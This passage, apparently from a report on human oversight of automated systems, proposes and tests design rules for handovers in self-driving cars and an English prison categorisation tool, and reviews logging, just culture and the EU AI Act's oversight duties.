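A prison service should also have to give regulators and courts the same account of its officers' role. If it avoids the rules on automated decisions by arguing that officers make the decisions, it should be able to show that they had the time and information to do so. If it defends an officer by arguing that he reasonably followed an approved tool, it should answer for the tool. At present it can make the first argument to a data protection regulator and the second to a court hearing a damages claim, and the prisoner may lose in both.

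## Design rules for a handover, and how to test that they are met

A carmaker that relies on drivers to take over, or a prison service that relies on officers to catch its software's mistakes, can test whether that reliance is justified before it harms anyone. The table gives eight rules for a late handover. Each rule addresses a failure in a real case or practice and comes with a test that a system could fail.

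| Rule | Failure it answers | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a person as a safeguard only if slow responders fit the time budget | Boeing assumed pilots would react within about four seconds, though one test pilot had taken more than ten | Share of first-time users who act in time when they don't expect a fault | Lower speeds, better sensors or more automatic braking |
| Alert when doubt arises, not when action is already due | Uber's test car sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact | Time from the first recorded doubt to the alert, and the share of alerts that needed a response | More false alarms |
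| Choose a default that is safe without an answer | Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than a second before 16 crashes | What happens when nobody responds | Blocked lanes, slower journeys, spare prison places |
| Never let one hurried answer cancel a safe default | A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after one remote worker's wrong answer | Share of deliberately wrong answers that lead to a dangerous action | Delay, and a second worker's time |
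| Give the decider the evidence and the authority to refuse | English prison officers may check a suggestion against a file that contains the same mistake | Share of planted errors that the decider corrects | Wider access to records, and time to read them |
| Limit cases per hour | A power cut left Waymo with a backlog of requests for confirmation | Share of planted errors caught as the workload rises | More staff |
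| Match liability to control | Prosecutors charged Uber's operator but not Uber | For each likely failure, who could prevent it and who would pay | Higher costs for manufacturers and institutions |
| Set a deadline for correcting known errors | Washington State postponed a repair 16 times while prisoners left early | Days from discovery to a stopgap, and to the repair | Manual work in the meantime |

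### Showing that slow drivers have enough time

To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 in 100 drivers can take over in time, a carmaker has to test 299 people if all of them succeed. This is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. If one driver fails, the carmaker has to test 473. A study with 97 participants, like the British simulator research, could at best rule out a failure rate above about 3 per cent.

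A handover test should count only each driver's first takeover, because people respond about a second faster the next time. Before that takeover, the driver should have a long, uneventful drive and no hint that a fault is coming.

Even when a handover passes its test, some drivers will respond too late. If drivers get 100,000 urgent requests a year and respond too late to one in 100, the outcome depends on the car alone 1,000 times a year. Engineers can test what the car does then by running every scenario in a simulator or on a test track with nobody responding, and recording what the car hits and how fast. If Uber had done this with a dummy pedestrian before its fatal crash in 2018, it would probably have found the car's one-second delay before braking.

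A prison service can't halt its operations while it waits for someone to decide, but it can count the days each prisoner spends in stricter conditions only because of the delay.

### Earlier alerts without constant alarms

Uber's software first changed its label for the pedestrian 5.2 seconds before impact. If the operator had responded as slowly as she had earlier in the trip, she would have needed 4.4 seconds of warning by the time-budget formula, so an alert at that moment would have come early enough.

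But drivers soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounds whenever the software's output is uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that this happens 30 times an hour and that one case in 3,000 is dangerous. The driver would hear an alarm every two minutes for an average of 100 hours before one that mattered.

*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) discusses a similar problem on ships with dynamic positioning, which holds a ship in place automatically. Operators described the work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", because when something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and it was hard to get an overview. Inappropriate alarms contributed to several accidents.

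A car can also slow down when its software is uncertain about what it has detected, before it alerts the driver. If Uber's car had braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the first time its software changed its classification of the object ahead, it would have stopped or nearly stopped before it reached the pedestrian. Slowing down at every uncertainty would annoy passengers and the drivers behind, so engineers would have to tune how hard the car brakes at each level of uncertainty. That is still easier than getting an inattentive person to react in time.

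In prisons, doubt usually means that information is missing or contradictory. HMPPS warns about using its violence estimate for people new to custody. That warning should appear beside the estimate on the officer's screen, where it can affect the decision.

### Wrong answers, refusals and caseloads

Engineers can test whether one hurried answer can cancel a safe default by deliberately giving the system wrong answers. In a simulation, they can tell a waiting car that no school bus is loading while its cameras show an extended stop arm, and count how often it drives on. They should also test what happens when no answer comes and when the answer arrives a minute late.

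Authority to refuse is harder to test, because people may formally have it but not dare to use it. Crootof and colleagues recall the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and, against his orders, did not respond with force. But someone who can keep a system safe only by disobeying orders does not have authority to refuse. A manager can check whether staff are free to refuse by comparing what happened to those who wrongly overrode the software with what happened to those who wrongly agreed with it.

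Caseloads should be as high as they can be while people still catch most planted errors. Reducing caseloads to that level can be affordable. English prison staff handle about 133,000 first classifications and reviews a year. Spending an extra 15 minutes on each would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 21 full-time posts across the whole prison service.

Remote assistance also needs a limit on how long cars wait during a sudden surge in requests. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once and Waymo's 70 or so workers took 30 seconds over each answer, the last car would wait about seven minutes. That would do little harm at the kerb but could be dangerous in an intersection that an ambulance needs to cross. Waymo could simulate such a surge for each city before adding more cars there.

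### When software narrows the choices

A designer might try to help a hurried person by removing the bad options. Faas, Uth and colleagues tested this in *Don't blame me* (2026) with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten flights. About 30 seconds into each flight, the drone got into difficulty and a sound marked the handover. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the person had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, the software left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. The correct action remained available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

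Only the people with a single option did better, choosing correctly more often and deciding faster. People with two options did no better than people with six, although with about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

The people with one option also felt less responsible for a crash than the others, and felt they had contributed less to it and understood less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ measurably between people with two options and people with six, so designers can apparently remove some bad options without making people feel less responsible.

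Safety therefore improved only when the person had nothing left to decide. The software produced the whole improvement, and the drone could have carried out the one remaining action without waiting for a click. Faas and colleagues ask whether a human overseer should be mandatory in such cases. Their software never removed a correct action while leaving wrong ones, the mistake a human safeguard would most need to catch. Participants could reject everything on the screen but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting could not save the drone either.

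Here the feeling of responsibility matched the facts fairly well, though it is not the same as legal liability. An organisation that leaves its staff only one usable option has automated the decision and should answer for it as an automated decision. A prison screen comes close to the one-option version if it lets an officer approve a category with one click but requires a page of reasons to change it.

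### Finding out why a person missed an error

Planted errors show how often a safeguard fails but not why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that helps find the cause. It defines human oversight as deliberate, assigned work and judges that work by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also be able to act, and an effective action must be available.

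Suppose a test plants a false statement in a prisoner's file, saying that the prisoner once escaped, and the officer misses the error. If nothing in the file contradicts the statement, the officer needs another source of information, and more training won't help. If a report on page 30 contradicts it, a better-designed screen might help the officer notice the report. An officer who read the report and dismissed it may need training. An officer who believed the report but was afraid to change the prisoner's category needs a different manager.

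The framework also separates oversight into three layers. In a prison, an officer would correct one man's category, an analyst would notice that the software rates too many men as dangerous, and a compliance officer would make the prison service fix it. The English trial in 2018 needed an analyst, because officers who each saw only a few cases could not have noticed that the tool was sending too many people to closed prisons.

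Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form that records who watches what and who may intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they identified a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other, much as Washington's prison staff had done. But the form sets no standard for passing, and filling it in does not show that anyone catches more errors.

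### Lessons from rail, nuclear power and medicine

Three American regulators require designers to take human limits into account, and Crootof and colleagues treat these rules as models. The Federal Railroad Administration's rules are the most detailed. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, explain what the automation is doing, and limit displays to seven colours. Related rules require companies to log hazards and record their assumptions about human performance, so that they can later compare them with experience. Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to record its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and a pilot who took ten seconds would have been evidence against it.

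After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring certain applicants for reactor construction permits to submit a control room design that reflects the best current knowledge of human factors. Separate guidelines, 563 pages long, give the details. The Food and Drug Administration requires makers of some medical devices to test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. It says much less about the design itself, partly because a device may be used in a dim room, a noisy ward or a moving ambulance.

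The railway approach suits cars better, because the task is much the same everywhere and a regulator can set limits measured in seconds. Prisons differ in their staff, caseloads and records, so the medical approach of testing with real users fits them better. Both approaches are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues caution that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify when nobody's life is at risk. All three of their models also depend on an expert agency that can enforce the rules.

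Aviation shows the value of introducing automation gradually. Calvert and colleagues attribute aviation's safety partly to small improvements that manufacturers made with pilots, and partly to systematic incident reporting. Drones developed outside this tradition, and studies from 2013 and 2014 put their accident rate at about 100 times that of piloted general aviation. Poor control design was a major cause. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of design, since people take more risks with an aircraft with nobody on board.

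### Testing after launch

A system that passes its tests before launch can still deteriorate as staff get used to it, managers raise caseloads and engineers change the software. Prison services can check for this by continuing to plant errors at a low rate. One a week for each officer gives about 50 a year, enough to estimate that officer's catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. If planted errors become much more common than real ones, officers may watch more closely than they otherwise would, which would inflate the measured catch rate.

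Carmakers cannot test drivers by placing a stationary lorry on a public motorway, so they have to learn from near misses and compare recorded response times with the ones they assumed. A fixed trigger for action helps. For example, a carmaker could commit to lowering the system's top speed if, over three months, more than one driver in 100 exceeds the assumed response time. It would have to announce the trigger before launch, because afterwards there will always be a reason to wait for more data.

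### What to record

An investigator needs to know what information the machine had, when it alerted the person, what the person saw and what they did. The table gives examples.

| Question | Car | Prison tool |
|---|---|---|
| What did the machine know? | Objects detected, their labels and predicted paths, software version | Each input with its source and date, the suggested category, software version |
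| When did it alert the person? | Time and cause of every signal | When the officer received the case, and any warning about missing data |
| What did the person see? | Displays, sounds and the direction of the driver's gaze | A copy of the screen at the time, and a list of the documents opened |
| What did the person do? | Every steering, pedal and button input, or none | Changes, reasons and time spent, and the manager's response |

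The logged times have to be precise. In Tempe, Uber's alarm sounded and the operator turned the wheel less than a fifth of a second apart, so a log accurate only to the second could not have shown which came first. A prison needs a copy of the screen the officer saw because files change. If staff correct a false statement in June, an investigator who opens the file in July can't tell that an officer relied on it in May.

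The manufacturer should not hold the only copy of the crash data. In the Florida case, a hacker recovered data that Tesla had said for years it did not have. A car could send an encrypted copy to an insurer or regulator after every serious crash.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary software logs, which record inputs, outputs and errors, miss how work passes between people and machines. It proposes also recording when authority changes hands, when someone checks the system, and who was responsible for the final decision. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a standard from the software security group OWASP already requires logs of important actions to include who approved each one and when.

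Keeping good records takes more than a logging program. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set one up in about 32 hours of staff time. The program recorded which customer organisation had used the AI, but not which person had checked the result. To record that, the company would have to rebuild its login and logging systems, and might run into privacy problems.

### Just culture

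Detailed records can also make people hide their mistakes. A prison manager could use a log of minutes per case to discipline slow officers, which would encourage the hurried approval that the log is meant to detect.

European aviation law deals with this through just culture, which spares front-line staff punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. The main benefit is that pilots and controllers who can safely admit a near miss will report problems that nobody else would have noticed.

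In the Austin incident, the principle would protect a remote worker who gave a wrong answer in good faith and then reported that the question was confusing. It would not protect an operator who watched television at the wheel. A prison officer who moved a man to an open prison for sound, recorded reasons would be safe from punishment even if the man absconded.

The difficult cases lie in between. Knowing that a decision turned out badly makes it look worse, and one remedy is to give the record to several colleagues without telling them the outcome and ask what they would have done. If most of them would have made the same decision, punishing the person is unfair and unlikely to prevent the next mistake.

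Just culture protects staff but does not compensate the victim. If staff are protected this way, the institution has to pay for the harm, or nobody will. Matching liability to control therefore has to cover compensation as well as punishment. Before launch, a buyer can list the ten most likely failures and write down, for each, who could prevent it and who would pay under the contract and the law. If those are different parties, the contract needs to change.

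### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act will turn some of these rules into legal duties for high-risk systems. The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers (the companies that develop a system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state.

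The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend it and report the problem. High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

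These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that Annex III includes law enforcement and the administration of justice, and advises companies not to count on another delay. Older systems are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

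A tool that predicts prisoners' reoffending in an EU country would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties. EU law does not apply to the English tool. These three articles also mostly do not apply to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law.

The final Act is better than the 2021 draft, which Crootof and colleagues criticised because users only had to follow the provider's instructions and nobody was responsible for the person and machine together. Article 26 now gives deployers their own duty to choose and support the overseer, but it does not mention time, so an officer with two minutes per case has to argue that time is a form of "support". Article 14 sets no response times either. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for checking compliance with the Act, fills this gap by testing whether a person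 can disregard, override and reverse the output within the time the operation allows.

The Act is also weak on automation bias. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, but knowing about a bias often does little to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers does not match the causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on an officer's screen but has no control over the officer's caseload.

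When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, one provision requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles the rule against relying on a single hurried answer. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate, which removes the second check where a wrong match may do the most harm.

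The logging duties also have gaps. This kind of remote identification is the only use for which the Act requires logs to identify the people who checked a result. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a record can satisfy the logging duty and still be useless as evidence that oversight was possible. Deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for prisons, where a wrong category may not come to light until a yearly review. A sensible period would be the prisoner's whole sentence plus the time allowed for legal claims.

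### Auditing the Uber car and the English prison tool

The audit below applies the eight rules to Uber's test car as it was on the night of the crash and to the English categorisation service under the 2025 policy. It also checks the record, because nobody could audit the rest without it. "Unknown" means the published evidence does not settle the point.

| Rule | Uber test car, March 2018 | English prison tool |
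|---|---|---|
| Slow responders fit the time budget | Fails. The alarm left 0.2 seconds, and braking alone needed 1.3 | Unknown. Officers have ten working days, but HMPPS gives no figures for time spent per case |
| Alert when doubt arises | Fails. Five seconds passed between the first change of label and the alarm | Partly passes. The service highlights signs of risk. Unknown whether it shows officers how reliable the violence estimate is |
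| Default is safe without an answer | Fails. The software delayed braking, and Uber had switched off Volvo's brakes | Partly passes. Doubtful cases go to a closed prison, which protects the public at the prisoner's expense |
| One hurried answer can't cancel a safe default | Does not apply. The car had no safe default to cancel | Partly passes. A manager has to approve the category. Unknown how many errors managers catch |
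| Evidence and authority to refuse | Partly passes. The operator could see the road and brake at any time, but the car gave no early sign of its doubts | Partly passes. Officers may change the suggestion, but the file can repeat its mistakes. Unknown how many errors they catch |
| Limited workload | Fails. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, who had to watch the road alone | Unknown. A prisoner and his co-author call the workload unmanageable, and HMPPS says the tool saves time |
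| Liability matches control | Fails in criminal law. The operator was the only one prosecuted | Fails. A prisoner in too high a category can usually get only a new decision |
| Deadline for known errors | Unknown before the crash. Uber fixed several faults before it resumed testing nine months later | Fails. Delays to reviews have no maximum length, and a successful challenge need not correct the OASys entry |
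| Adequate record | Passes. Investigators could reconstruct the car's decisions and the operator's glances | Partly passes. Officers record their reasons. Unknown whether the service keeps a copy of what they saw |

Uber's car did badly on almost everything except record-keeping, which is why so much is known about its failures. The prison tool has fewer clear failures, but an "unknown" should not count as a pass. HMPPS relies on its officers as a safeguard and has the data to check whether they act as one.

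Finding out would take little of officers' time. A test of 200 cases, 100 with a planted error and 100 unaltered, would take them 100 hours at half an hour per case. The panel would also need time to prepare the cases. If the service spent half an hour on every real case, 100 hours would be less than 0.2 per cent of the time it spends on categorisation in a year.
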